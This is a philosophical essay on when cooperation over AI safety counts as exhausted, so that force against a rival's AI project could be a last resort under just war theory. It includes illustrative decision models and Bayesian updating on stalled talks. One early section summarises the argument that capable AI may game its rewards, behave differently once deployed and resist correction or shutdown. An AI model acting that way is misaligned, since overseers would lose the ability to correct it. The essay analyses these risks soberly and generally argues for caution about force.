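# When Cooperation on AI Safety Counts as Exhausted: Last-Resort Claims for Decisive Action

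## What it means to say that cooperation on AI safety is exhausted

In the ethics of war, the condition of last resort permits force only when no acceptable peaceful option remains. The condition has recently entered the debate about artificial intelligence. The notes to a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), reserve military action for the point at which "all other diplomacy has failed". Someone has to judge when that point has come. Suppose a government believes that a rival country's AI project could kill everyone, including its own citizens. After two years of talks, the two countries have agreed only on a hotline and a date for the next meeting. An adviser tells the head of government that nothing else remains to try, and that the country should stop the project by force while it still can.

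The adviser is recommending decisive action, meaning coercive action taken without the target's consent to stop an AI project. The case is invented, but researchers take its outline seriously. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might be tempted to go to war to deny a rival the advantages of AI that matches human abilities. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that states would attack: leaders may dismiss the danger as science fiction, an attack might not end the rival's programme, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. They still think a state might take the risk, especially if a rival's AI systems were visibly and quickly improving themselves.

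### The danger in dispute

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues set out an argument that it could be catastrophic. Developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, but the reward only approximates what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect it. Good behaviour in training also reveals little about why a system behaves well, so it may act differently once in use. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources, and harder to reach after a shutdown. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would therefore have an incentive to resist correction, and it could destroy people as a by-product, without hostility towards them. If all this is right, the time to stop such a system is before it becomes superintelligent, which explains the adviser's urgency.

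Some who accept the argument put the risk very high. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls human extinction an unacceptably likely result of the present course. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

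Others reject this picture. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without becoming anything like a separate species. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that engineers can increase without limit, because every system is good at some problems and bad at others and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes that argument and replies that newer models are plainly more intelligent than older ones and that, if the trend continues, some model will pass the human level. Pinker later distinguished AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Rose Hadshar, whose 2023 review of the evidence Rendall and colleagues quote, found it hard to be extremely confident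 in either direction.

People who believe AI is dangerous still need to know whether peaceful means have run out before they call decisive action a last resort. Sceptics need to know too, so that they can answer a government that believes in the danger.

### Four cooperative routes

There are four cooperative routes, meaning ways to reduce AI danger by consent or law. Treaties bind states to measures as strong as a full halt or as modest as the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. Regulation needs no foreign consent, because a government binds the developers under its own jurisdiction. Voluntary coordination is restraint without law, among companies or among states. For example, *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's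 public models. Finally, people who hold no office can use lawful campaigning and litigation to put pressure on those who do.

The routes support each other. A campaign can produce a law, and a law at home can make a government's offer abroad more believable. Judging any one route only by its own results is therefore risky.

Which routes a government must try before cooperation counts as exhausted also depends on what it fears. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study the fear that a rival will succeed in building powerful AI and use it to end other countries' independence. They propose that the leading state reassure its rivals by making it impossible, or damaging to itself, to exploit its advantage, for example through public pledges that it would suffer for breaking. They concede that such pledges are hard to make credible if the possible gain is large enough, and harder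 still because a country's leaders and their aims change. They add that a rival that is unsure whether such dominance is possible may need much less reassurance. Reassurance about intentions would not help the government in the opening case, which fears that its rival will lose control of what it builds. Evidence of working safety measures might help, as might an agreed halt.

### Stalled, failed and exhausted

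Suppose an old tree in a neighbour's garden leans over a family's roof and will probably come down in the winter gales. In June the family writes to the neighbour and hears nothing, because he is abroad until August. That approach has stalled, meaning it produces no result now but has a realistic chance of producing one in time. If the neighbour comes home, reads the letters and refuses in writing ever to touch the tree, the approach has failed, because it has no realistic chance of producing a sufficient result in time. The family may still go to the council or to court. Its peaceful options are exhausted only when each one has failed or the family has rightly judged it futile without trying it, for example because the court has no hearing date before spring.

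The definition lets people leave a route untried, or give it up, if it is futile. This is the part most open to abuse, because people can rely on a prediction of failure instead of an attempt. But without it, the family would have to file a claim that no judge could hear before the tree fell.

Whether cooperation can still succeed "in time" depends on when the danger is expected. If forecasters move the first gale forward to July, the unanswered letter changes from stalled to failed, although neither the family nor the neighbour has done anything. With AI, the forecast is disputed. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many now expect this within a decade. In November 2026, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution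 called an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely "for the foreseeable future". That sounds like failure to a government that expects the danger in 2028, but one that expects it in the 2040s could agree with Chan and still call the treaty stalled.

The word "sufficient" leaves the adviser similar room for interpretation. If the neighbour offers to prop the tree up rather than fell it, the family must decide whether a prop is enough. If a government accepts nothing less than the rival dismantling its whole AI industry, every route will fail because of the standard the government chose.

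The word "every" needs care, because several unlikely routes can together offer a substantial chance of success. Suppose that each of the four routes has a one-in-ten chance. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. An adviser who dismisses each route in turn as a long shot could therefore conclude that "nothing remains" when there is still a one-in-three chance that something will work. In practice the routes are linked, which usually lowers the total. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, and a president with that view can both block a treaty and weaken federal regulation. If the four routes could only succeed or fail together, the chance would be 10 per cent. The actual figure lies somewhere between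 the two, and the definitions do not specify how small a chance has to be before it stops being realistic.

### Last resort among the just war conditions

Just war theory is the branch of ethics that tries to justify some wars while limiting them all. Lazar, in *War*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, gives the usual six conditions for going to war:

- Just cause: the war aims to avert a wrong of the right kind.
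- Legitimate authority: the body that fights has the standing to do so.
- Right intention: it fights for that cause and does not use it as a cover.
- Reasonable prospects of success.
- Proportionality: the good that the war achieves outweighs the harm, after weighing both morally.
- Last resort, or necessity: no less harmful means would achieve the aim.

The Oxford Handbook chapter *Last Resort and Proportionality* takes the "last" resort to be the least evil means of resistance. On this reading, "last" mainly describes a comparison between options, so a government need not try every conceivable one in turn. This partly answers the philosopher Michael Walzer's complaint that there is always something else to do.

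*The Ethics of War. Part II* (Begby, Reichberg and Syse 2012) describes it as a commonplace that a war must satisfy all six conditions, and that just cause comes first because the others don't come into play without it. On this account, if the adviser is right, that settles one of the six conditions. Lazar thinks the checklist unhelpful. He holds that only proportionality and necessity are strictly required, and that the other conditions matter as steps towards judging those two. This helps the adviser little, because proportionality is a separate test that still has to be met.

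Proportionality compares the use of force with doing nothing, while necessity compares it with all the other options. Killing an attacker may be proportionate to the threat but unnecessary if a blow would have stopped him. A war can also be the only means to its end and still do more harm than the end justifies. Begby and colleagues give the examples of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, where Western powers may well have had just cause to intervene against the Soviet invasions, but the danger of nuclear war made intervention look grossly disproportionate. The same objection applies to attacking a nuclear-armed state's AI project.

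Even if no response is disproportionate to the death of everyone, a government deciding beforehand has only probabilities to go on. Lazar says that it must weigh expected harms, allowing for the chance that the threat never materialises and the chance that force fails to avert it. The verdict therefore depends on how likely the government thinks a catastrophe from superintelligence is. A government that puts the danger at 1 per cent and one that puts it at 50 per cent can agree about every fact of the diplomacy and still reach opposite verdicts. Barnett and Scher, who are deeply worried about extinction, still prefer an internationally coordinated halt, and they rate the risk of war as high in a world where states hold back AI development by threatening sabotage.

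Just cause is doubtful too. Traditional theory recognises national defence and the prevention of mass atrocity as just causes. Stopping a laboratory that may have a terrible accident fits neither well, since its builders are attacking no one. Begby and colleagues report wide, if reluctant, acceptance of pre-emptive strikes against an imminent attack, but not of preventive war against a threat that a state is still building. Lazar, in *Just War Theory*, connects this with last resort, because the more distant a threat is, the more likely it is that something other than fighting can remove it. It is therefore hardest to show that cooperation is exhausted when decisive action is taken early.

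### Who says that nothing remains

Which options remain to be tried depends on the actor. A state has the most. It can negotiate, regulate its own developers and offer reassurance, and if it is building advanced AI itself, it can also slow down. Slowing down is easy to overlook because people in a race tend to see their own project as a defence. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should work on safety both alone and with others to avoid provoking such a race. An American adviser who declared talks hopeless without considering a slowdown would have skipped an option that doesn't require anyone else's agreement.

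A coalition of states can offer more, for example shared access to markets or technology in return for a halt. But unlike a single state, it may fail because its members never agree on what to offer. In that case the target has refused nothing, so the deadlock doesn't show that the target is unwilling to cooperate.

A company cannot sign a treaty, but it can stop its own work, publish what it knows, let a competitor test its models and ask a government to step in. It is probably also a commercial rival of the project it calls dangerous, and it has no standing to use force.

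An activist has the fewest powers, which are to vote, protest, sue, persuade or resign. These can work suddenly. Prospect's sceptical essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI* traces the political scramble of autumn 2026 to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a junior Anthropic researcher who accused his employers of gambling with people's lives. The essay criticises the panic and calls it odd that his resignation set it off, since others had issued the same warnings for years. Public attention is not the same as legislation, but the episode casts doubt on the judgement of any campaigner who had concluded the year before that nobody would listen.

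An activist's lack of state authority may not be decisive, since some philosophers hold that individuals need no state's permission to defend lives, and Lazar agrees as far as life and liberty go. He adds that when some members of a group fight on behalf of the whole, it matters that the group has authorised them. A person who attacks an AI project in the name of humanity has no such authorisation. Last resort is the harder condition to meet, because an activist's peaceful options include persuading people and institutions that have more options. One person may have done all they can while legislatures, courts and foreign ministries have barely begun. To show exhaustion, the activist would have to show that none of them will act in time, which is a larger claim than a state makes about its own diplomacy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, likewise separate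 the deterrence between states that they analyse from proposals for a "pivotal act", a drastic unilateral step that a private group might take.

Whoever makes the adviser's claim, it raises three questions that need evidence to answer. First, how can anyone tell failure from delay, when negotiations and campaigns go quiet for long periods both before they succeed and before they collapse? Second, how far should others trust the judgement of the person who declares failure, who may want the action for other reasons or may have misread a silence? Third, if the two sides are due to meet again next month, is the claim false, or can a government rightly decide that the meeting will achieve nothing?

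## Philosophical arguments: what must be tried before force is a last resort

Philosophers disagree about what last resort requires, and the answer determines whether a meeting next month defeats the claim that nothing remains to try. On a sequential reading, a government must first try every peaceful option. On a reasonable-prospect reading, it need only try the options that have a real chance of working, for a reasonable time. On a comparative reading, it must show that force would do better than each alternative once the harms of every option are counted.

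A single case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that the rival country's largest developer has begun training a new model. The government's experts expect the training run to finish in ten weeks and fear that nobody will be able to control the model. In three weeks, delegations from the two countries will meet to discuss a draft agreement under which the developer would halt the run at an agreed point and let experts from both sides test the partly trained model. The government's experts give the talks a 30 per cent chance of producing this halt in time. The adviser thinks that using force now has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the run. A real government's estimates would be less exact.

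### Trying every peaceful option

In a textbook, Helen Frowe gives the standard form of the sequential reading, that a war can be just only after all other means of averting the threat have run out. Aloyo (2015), in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*, quotes her and explains that this reading is attractive because war foreseeably kills innocent people, so a government that can reach the same end without killing them must do so. Lango (2014), in *The Ethics of Armed Conflict*, remarks that negotiating is sometimes the most effective way to get clear evidence that negotiation won't work. He is writing about talks held during a war, but the point applies at least as well beforehand, since a rival's refusal is better evidence than a prediction that it would refuse.

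Walzer objects to the sequential reading of last resort because there is always something else to do. A government that must try everything first can never reach the last option, or can never know that it has. Taken literally, this reading would forbid every war. A pacifist could accept that, but most people who defend last resort think some wars are permissible.

The reading also demands steps that nobody expects to work. In an earlier version of his argument, *The Last of Last Resort* (2014), Aloyo imagines a world of 26 states in which state A commits atrocities with state B's support, and the others can impose sanctions only on states C to Z. They would have to impose those useless sanctions before they could intervene to protect A's victims. In theory a government could rush through the steps, opening talks and imposing sanctions within a few hours, and then announce that it had tried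 everything, but most measures take time to work. Aloyo also considers a milder reading, on which war must be the only possible way to achieve the aim. He objects that almost any option has some slight chance of working, so it would be very hard to know when a government had met the condition.

In the case of the training run, the sequential reading makes the adviser's claim false today. The claim would still be false in the ninth week if anyone had one more proposal to make, so the run could finish while the delegations were still scheduling their next session. An advantage of this reading is that a forecast alone can't satisfy it. But most people drawn to it will want to count only the remaining options that could work in time, and that is the reasonable-prospect reading.

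### Trying what has a real chance

Anyone who calls a route exhausted once it has failed, or once people have rightly judged it futile, is using the reasonable-prospect reading. In the most plausible form that Aloyo considers, a government must give every peaceful option with a reasonable chance of success enough time to work. Lango quotes a similar test from a 2004 United Nations panel, which asked whether governments had explored every non-military option, "with reasonable grounds for believing that other measures will not succeed". This answers Walzer, because governments can skip hopeless options and need to try the others only for a limited time.

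Lango's version is the most detailed. He argues that nobody may pursue a goal by military action while it is still reasonable to pursue it by a non-military measure. To rule out a measure, whoever wants to use force must describe it in sufficient detail and prove one of three things by clear and convincing evidence: that it would not achieve the goal, that its harms would outweigh its benefits, or that it would be substantially more awful than force. The detail is useful because nobody can test the claim that diplomacy won't work, but people can test whether the rival will refuse an inspected halt, offered on equal terms, before the tenth week.

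Lango also argues that a government must try peaceful measures such as talks before coercive ones such as sanctions, and must make any reasonable threat of force before using force. He warns that threats are themselves dangerous, and a threat might lead the rival to speed up the run. Still, an adviser who goes straight from talks to force has skipped steps such as sanctions and threats.

Lango applies his principle to Darfur, the region of western Sudan where war broke out in 2003, by imagining a debate in the UN Security Council between members who want to intervene and members who want to keep negotiating. In March 2004, both groups agree that nobody has clear and convincing evidence against talks. By April 2005, a ceasefire agreement is a year old, the talks have not resumed since December, and 10,000 or more people may be dying each month. The interventionists concede that nobody can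 prove the talks will fail, but they argue that continuing to talk while so many civilians die would be substantially more awful than a limited intervention. Lango imagines a compromise in which the Council imposes a no-fly zone and the talks go on. In July 2011, when the fighting is only sporadic, both groups agree to try negotiation first.

So talks under way rule out force only if they can succeed in time and waiting for them isn't much worse than fighting. In the training-run case, most people would call a 30 per cent chance of success a real one, so the adviser's claim fails. It fails clearly on Lango's version, since a 70 per cent chance that the talks will fail is not clear and convincing evidence that they will. The adviser could argue, as the Darfur interventionists did, that waiting would be worse than fighting. But the interventionists could point to thousands of deaths every month,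 while the adviser has only a forecast that experts dispute.

The verdict could change if the run were due to finish in two weeks, before the delegations met, because the scheduled talks would then have no chance. The government would still have to ask for an earlier meeting, since the negotiators could agree to one.

The weak point of this reading is the word "reasonable". If a government sets the threshold at a 25 per cent chance of success, talks with a 26 per cent chance would rule out force, however little harm it would do, while talks with a 24 per cent chance would count for nothing. Any threshold would treat nearly identical prospects in opposite ways, and an adviser who wants to justify force would need to lower a borderline estimate by only a few points.

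### Comparing force with each alternative

The comparative reading has no such bar. One version of it is the reading of "last" as "least evil" in *Last Resort and Proportionality*. Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) gives the fullest account of how the comparison works.

Lazar starts from the idea that a defensive harm is necessary if the defender can't avert the threat with less harm. He then adds harm to bystanders, which weighs more than harm to the attacker, and judges the defender by what a reasonable person would conclude from the evidence the defender has. Suppose a hidden button under the defender's desk would raise an impenetrable barrier, but he doesn't know about it and couldn't be expected to. Lazar counts shooting the attacker as necessary. In almost every real case there is some less lethal method that the defender would use if he knew how, so a test based on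 all the facts would rule out nearly all lethal defence. This also partly answers Walzer, because a government need not know that no other option exists, but it must look as hard as a reasonable government would.

Options also differ in how likely they are to work. Suppose that disarming the attacker would break her rib and has a 0.5 chance of saving the defender, while shooting her dead has a 0.9 chance. The simple idea would require him to disarm her, even if that had only a one-in-ten chance of saving him. Lazar considers letting the defender kill whenever no gentler option has an equal or better chance, but rejects this because he could then kill her merely to raise his chance from 0.85 to 0.9. Lazar therefore gives up fixed rules and compares the options in pairs, asking whether the extra risk that the more harmful option averts justifies the extra risk of harm that it inflicts. An option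 that inflicts 15 units of harm to avert 14 is unnecessary if another inflicts 10 to avert 10, because the five extra units of harm inflicted avert only four more.

Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, similarly holds that a war is a last resort only if its benefits minus its harms come out better than those of any alternative. He points out that trying diplomacy can do harm, because an aggressor may use the time to strengthen its army and make the eventual war bloodier. He also limits which benefits count, so ending a recession would not help justify a war. In the case of the training run, this limit would probably stop the adviser from counting his own country's commercial lead in favour of force.

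On this reading, the talks are one more option to weigh. Talks alone have a 30 per cent chance of stopping the run, and force now has a 60 per cent chance. But the government could also talk first and use force only if the talks fail. If force would still have a 50 per cent chance a few weeks later, the combined chance is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65 per cent. Force now would then be unnecessary, because talking first would be more likely to stop the run and would have a 30 per cent chance of doing so without force.

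Suppose instead that the delay would cut the chance of success by force to 20 per cent. The combined chance falls to 44 per cent, 16 points lower than if the government used force now. Whether that difference justifies using force now depends on how dangerous the finished system would be. If the government thinks the system has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, using force now rather than waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe by only 1.6 percentage points. The government must weigh that reduction against the people whom force would kill and the chance of a wider war. How much delay to accept in general is a question for formal models.

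This reading's weak point is that the verdict depended on whether force would have a 50 or a 20 per cent chance of success after the delay, a figure the adviser would probably supply. Hurka concedes that governments can only roughly estimate a war's consequences in advance, and that reasonable people weigh lives, freedom and money differently. Under this reading, a government may also use force while talks have a good chance of success, provided that it thinks the gain is large enough. But the comparison never obliges anyone to use force, because several options can pass Lazar's test and he leaves the defender free to choose a gentler one that is less likely to work.

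### Aloyo's argument for dropping the condition

Aloyo thinks that just war theory would be better without last resort. He says the requirement assumes a moral difference between violence, which he defines as direct physical force against people's bodies, and non-violence. He suspects that many people start from the truth that violence is generally worse and mistakenly conclude that it is always worse. In his view, what matters is how many innocent people a policy harms and how severely.

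Aloyo then describes a country with a just cause that can choose between war and economic sanctions. The two are equally likely to succeed, but the sanctions would kill twice as many innocent people. On the sequential and reasonable-prospect readings, the country must impose the sanctions, which Aloyo thinks cannot be right.

Sanctions do kill people. Aloyo cites estimates of deaths under the sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s, though he notes that other scholars dispute them. He also cites Susan Allen and David Lektzian, who found that major sanctions had more than twice the effect of major military conflicts on healthy life expectancy.

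Aloyo also applies the argument to talks, although they coerce nobody. Suppose that, soon after the Rwandan genocide began in 1994, negotiators had a reasonable chance of ending it within two weeks. Suppose also that an armed intervention would have killed half as many people as died during those two weeks, and that fewer than half of the people it killed would have been innocent. Waiting for the talks would then have led to about four times as many innocent deaths as intervening, or more. Governments chose talks and sanctions in Syria, and Aloyo says that even a reasonable chance of successful talks was not in itself a good reason to refrain from intervening there. He does not claim that intervention would definitely have been right.

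Delay can also give a government that sees war coming time to arm itself, so that a later war would kill more people or have too little chance of success to be permissible.

Only the comparative reading gives the right answer in these cases, since it would have the country reject the deadlier sanctions. Aloyo objects that this reading repeats what just war theory already contains. In an earlier article, Hurka had described a version of proportionality that also requires a government to choose the least harmful of the options that pass the usual test. If proportionality already rules out needless harm, a separate last-resort condition adds nothing. Aloyo also thinks the word "last" invites mistakes because people understand it in such different ways.

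### Replies to Aloyo

Aloyo's proposal to drop the term "last resort" changes less than it seems to, because he still compares force with its alternatives. On his view, a policy is permissible only if it is likely to do severe harm to the fewest innocent people and also meets the other conditions of just war theory. A government that wants to use force must still show that the peaceful alternatives would be likely to severely harm more innocent people. The comparative reading of last resort therefore accounts for his cases, and citing him does little to help an adviser argue against further talks.

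It is also unclear which condition is redundant. Aloyo treats the comparison between options as part of proportionality, whereas Lazar treats it as part of necessity. On Lazar's definitions, any necessary harm is also proportionate, as long as the defender has at least one proportionate option, such as doing no harm. But a proportionate harm can be unnecessary, so on his account a theorist could more easily drop proportionality than necessity.

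Other philosophers see a reason to keep both. Uniacke's *The Condition of Last Resort* (2018) models last resort on necessity in self-defence. Necessity then depends mainly on predicting whether anything less harmful would work reliably enough, while proportionality depends on judging whether the aim is worth the harm. In the English case of Dudley and Stephens (1884), two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy. The jury accepted that they would probably have died otherwise, but the court still held that they had committed murder. Separating the questions also helps with AI, because one critic may oppose the adviser for thinking the danger slight and another for expecting the talks to succeed, and different evidence would change their minds.

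Walzer also argues for keeping the condition because war regularly brings horrors that nobody foresaw. Aloyo replies that governments should build this uncertainty into their estimates, and that peaceful policies have unforeseen effects too. In principle he is right. But if governments tend to underestimate the horrors of wars they want to fight, telling them to estimate carefully won't help much, whereas a rule that blocks force in close cases will prevent some of their mistakes. Hurka adds a moral reason for caution in close cases. Just war theory gives more weight to the harm a government does than to the harm it merely allows, so a war that saves slightly more innocent people than it kills is not justified. Aloyo's Rwandan example probably still works, because the margin there is so large.

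Most of his cases don't carry over to AI. Sanctions can kill, and a genocide continues while diplomats talk, but a meeting about a training run harms nobody, and in the example no one need die during the ten weeks. His point about delay does carry over, because the run gets closer to completion while the delegations talk. The adviser's case for acting now therefore depends entirely on a forecast of what the finished system will do.

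### Sincere attempts and wrecked talks

A government could appear to pass any of these tests by holding talks that it never meant to succeed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Lango cites, commits states to negotiate "in good faith". In practice, a sincere government will offer terms that the other side could accept, give it time to answer, and be ready to settle if it agrees.

Lango distinguishes measures that need the other side's cooperation, such as negotiation, from measures that one side can take alone, such as peaceful protest. This distinction helps to explain why sincerity matters. Negotiation needs both sides, so its failure does not show who was at fault. A government that demanded far more than an inspected halt would not learn whether its rival would have accepted one. On the sequential and reasonable-prospect readings, that government has not yet tried to negotiate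 a halt. On the comparative reading, past talks matter only as evidence of what future talks might achieve, and sham talks are very poor evidence.

Even insincere talks can sometimes do good. Lango thinks China has no just cause for attacking Taiwan but must still negotiate before doing so, because the last-resort requirement applies even to a state whose cause is unjust. He hopes the delay would keep Taiwan functionally independent until China became more liberal. With the training run, though, delay helps the project, and the rival may be talking only to gain time to finish the run.

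The government could test whether the rival is only playing for time by asking it to suspend the run while the delegations meet. A pause would delay a rival that wants an agreement by a few weeks, but it would deny a stalling rival what it hoped to gain from the talks. A refusal would not prove bad faith, since the rival might fear that the government would use the pause to get ahead. The government could address that fear by suspending its own comparable work.

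When Hurka judges whether a war is proportionate, he compares it only with alternatives that involve no wrongdoing. A nation therefore can't make a destructive war look proportionate by pointing out that it would otherwise fight an even worse war without a just cause. By the same reasoning, a government that wrecked the talks shouldn't be able to cite its own unjustified refusal as a limit on its options. If the rival has accepted the draft and the government plans to reject it, the peaceful option is still available, because the government could decide to sign.

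Past misconduct is a harder case. Suppose the government walked out of the talks a year ago for no good reason, and the run will now finish in a week. The people in danger did nothing wrong, and it would be strange if they lost their protection because of what the government did.

One of Lazar's examples suggests an answer. A man is standing on a pressure pad, and a woman is about to break his wrist. If he stays there, a dart will kill her, and if he lifts his foot, another dart will put her in hospital for a year. Both harms are out of proportion to a broken wrist. Lazar concludes that the man should lift his foot because that is the lesser wrong, but that he cannot claim justified self-defence. A government that had wrecked the talks would be in a similar but worse position, since it had helped to create the situation. It might be able to argue that force was the least bad option left,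 but it could not cite the failure of the talks as a justification. Before using force, it should at least withdraw whatever demand ended the talks and ask a third country to mediate.

If the rival wrecked the talks, the failure counts against further negotiation. Some people would go further and give less weight to the deaths of the rival's citizens, because the rival government had made the attack necessary. Hurka discusses a similar argument about armies that hide among civilians and finds no clear answer, although he notes that in international law one side's violations seem not to release the other from its obligations. This argument for discounting deaths is weak for AI talks, because most of the people a war would kill had no part in the negotiations.

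### The burden of proof

Lango puts the whole burden of proof on those who want to use force. They must presume that a non-military measure is still reasonable until they prove otherwise with clear and convincing evidence. In American law, that standard is stricter than "more likely than not" but less strict than "beyond reasonable doubt". If they don't meet it, they must keep trying peaceful means. If they do, they must still meet the other conditions for a just war before using force.

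Lazar and Aloyo set a lower standard. Lazar asks what a reasonable agent would judge on the available evidence, but leaves open exactly what makes an agent reasonable. Aloyo asks for the most accurate estimates possible.

The objection to Lango's standard is strongest when the possible harm is greatest. The adviser can point out that, by insisting on clear and convincing evidence that the talks will fail, the government accepts a 70 per cent chance that the run will finish. If the finished system had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, the government would be accepting a 7 per cent risk of extinction, which no government would tolerate from a power station.

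The size of the stakes is a strong reason to act, but not necessarily to use force, because sanctions and a better offer may still be available. Force could also cause a disaster, particularly against a nuclear-armed state. Since using force wrongly and holding back wrongly could both be irreversible, the size of the stakes does not settle who should bear the burden of proof.

Other considerations favour putting the burden of proof on the government that wants to act. It would do the killing, it would choose the moment, and much of its evidence would probably be secret, so outsiders could not check it. How much proof it should need is less clear. Lango applies the same principle to every military action, large or small. On a comparative view, it would make sense to require more proof as the harm from a mistaken attack rises, which would make the standard very high for an attack that could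 start a nuclear war.

The adviser also has to be right that the finished system would be dangerous, that the talks will fail, and that force would stop the run. If he is 80 per cent sure of each and they are independent, the chance that he is right about all three is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. He could therefore be confident of each claim and still recommend a war when there is a nearly even chance that at least one of them is wrong.

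Lango holds that the burden of proof continues after the fighting starts. At each critical juncture, the government must prove that negotiation would still be unreasonable, and it must stop fighting when it can no longer prove this, even if it is winning. If the rival offered an inspected halt two days after an attack began, and there was a reasonable chance that the offer was sincere, the government would have to cease fire and return to negotiations.

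## Models and treaty records: telling stalled talks from failed ones

Under the comparative reading of last resort, force has to be better than every alternative, and one alternative is nearly always to keep talking a little longer. Whether a government should keep talking depends on the prospects of the talks, the time left, and how good the drastic option is. A short calculation shows how these factors combine.

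### A rule for waiting

The rule below is an illustration and doesn't come from the literature. In each period, say a year, the talks have a chance *s* of producing a sufficient agreement, which ends the danger. There is also a chance *d* that the window for action closes, after which action is impossible or useless and the catastrophe follows, with a loss of *L*. Otherwise nothing changes in that period. *A* is the expected loss from acting now, including the harm the action does and the chance that it fails to prevent the catastrophe.

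A government that waits a year, and acts then if nothing has changed, has an expected loss of *dL* + (1 − *s* − *d*)*A*. Acting now has an expected loss of *A*. Waiting is better if the first figure is smaller, which simplifies to:

*d*(*L* − *A*) < *sA*

The left-hand side is the chance of missing the window, multiplied by how much worse missing it is than acting now. The right-hand side is the chance of an agreement, multiplied by the loss the government avoids if it never has to act.

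Let *L* be 100. Suppose the action does harm of 30 and works 40 per cent of the time. Then *A* is 30 + 0.6 × 100, or 90. Waiting is better if 10*d* is less than 90*s*, so the government should wait unless closure is more than nine times as likely as agreement. Now suppose the action does harm of only 10 and works 90 per cent of the time. *A* is then 10 + 0.1 × 100, or 20. Waiting is better only if 80*d* is less than 20*s*, so the government should wait only if agreement is more than four times as likely as closure.

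Suppose two governments, each with one of these two options, are in the same talks, where each year brings a 5 per cent chance of agreement and a 10 per cent chance of closure. By this rule the first should wait and the second should act, even though they agree about everything that has happened in the talks. On the comparative reading, exhaustion therefore depends on how good the drastic option is as well as on the talks. Some people will count that against the comparative reading, because a government could make diplomacy count as exhausted sooner by buying better weapons. A dispute about whether talks are exhausted may also really be a dispute about whether an attack would work.

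If the chances stay the same from year to year, the rule is simpler. The probability that the window closes before the talks succeed is *d*/(*s* + *d*), and waiting is better as long as that probability multiplied by *L* is less than *A*. The first government should therefore wait unless it thinks the probability is above 90 per cent, while the second should act once it thinks the probability is above 20 per cent.

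Both cases assume that the catastrophe is certain if nobody stops the project, which hardly anyone believes. If the catastrophe has only a 10 per cent chance of happening, the expected loss from doing nothing is 10, while the expected loss from the second action is 10 + 0.1 × 10, or 11, so acting is worse. The second action beats doing nothing only if the catastrophe is more than about 11 per cent likely, and the first only if it is more than 75 per cent likely. A government that doesn't think the catastrophe is likely enough to justify acting has no reason to ask whether the talks are exhausted.

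The rule's most doubtful assumption is that action does not harm the talks. Both cases count a successful action as the end of the danger, but the country that suffered it might rebuild in secret and refuse to negotiate limits on its next project. Suppose the second action, when it works, leaves a 30 per cent chance that a later project causes the catastrophe because agreement is no longer possible. *A* then rises from 20 to 47, and waiting is better as long as agreement is at least slightly more likely than closure.

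The rule also assumes that an agreement would be permanent and fully effective, and that acting next year would bring no greater losses than acting this year, even though a rival may use the time to arm. Both assumptions favour waiting. Treating *s* as fixed favours acting now, because the government is one of the negotiators and could raise *s* with a better offer.

### What silence proves

*s* is the figure in the rule that people revise as talks drag on. A government can't see directly whether the talks are live, meaning they still have a realistic chance, or dead. It sees only that another year has passed without a result. Bayes' rule specifies how much such evidence should change a belief.

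Suppose the government starts out 60 per cent confident that the talks are live, and thinks live talks have a 20 per cent chance of producing an agreement each year. Out of 100 such negotiations, 60 would be live and 40 dead. Each year one in five of the remaining live ones reaches agreement, so after three years about 29 have succeeded and 31 have not. None of the 40 dead ones has succeeded either, so about 31 of the 71 negotiations without an agreement, or 43 per cent, are live.

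After three years without an agreement, the government's estimate of the chance that talks are stalled rather than failed has dropped only from 60 per cent to 43. It would take twelve years without an agreement to bring that estimate below 10 per cent. The overall chance of an agreement in the coming year has also fallen, from 12 per cent to just under 9. For a government with the second, more effective action, the yearly chance of closure that would justify acting drops from 3 per cent to a little over 2. Estimates of closure are necessarily rough, so a change that small shouldn't determine whether the government acts.

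Silence is stronger evidence that talks have failed when comparable negotiations usually finish quickly. If live talks had a 50 per cent chance of success each year, three silent years would cut the government's confidence that the talks were still live from 60 per cent to 16. If comparable negotiations normally took much longer, the same three years would lower it only slightly.

Some events are also much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose a country is five times as likely to publicly refuse to discuss any limit when its talks are dead as when they are live. One such refusal would lower the probability that the talks are live from 60 per cent to 23 per cent, about as much as seven years without a result would. But countries also refuse things in public as a bargaining tactic, and if that is common, a refusal is weaker evidence.

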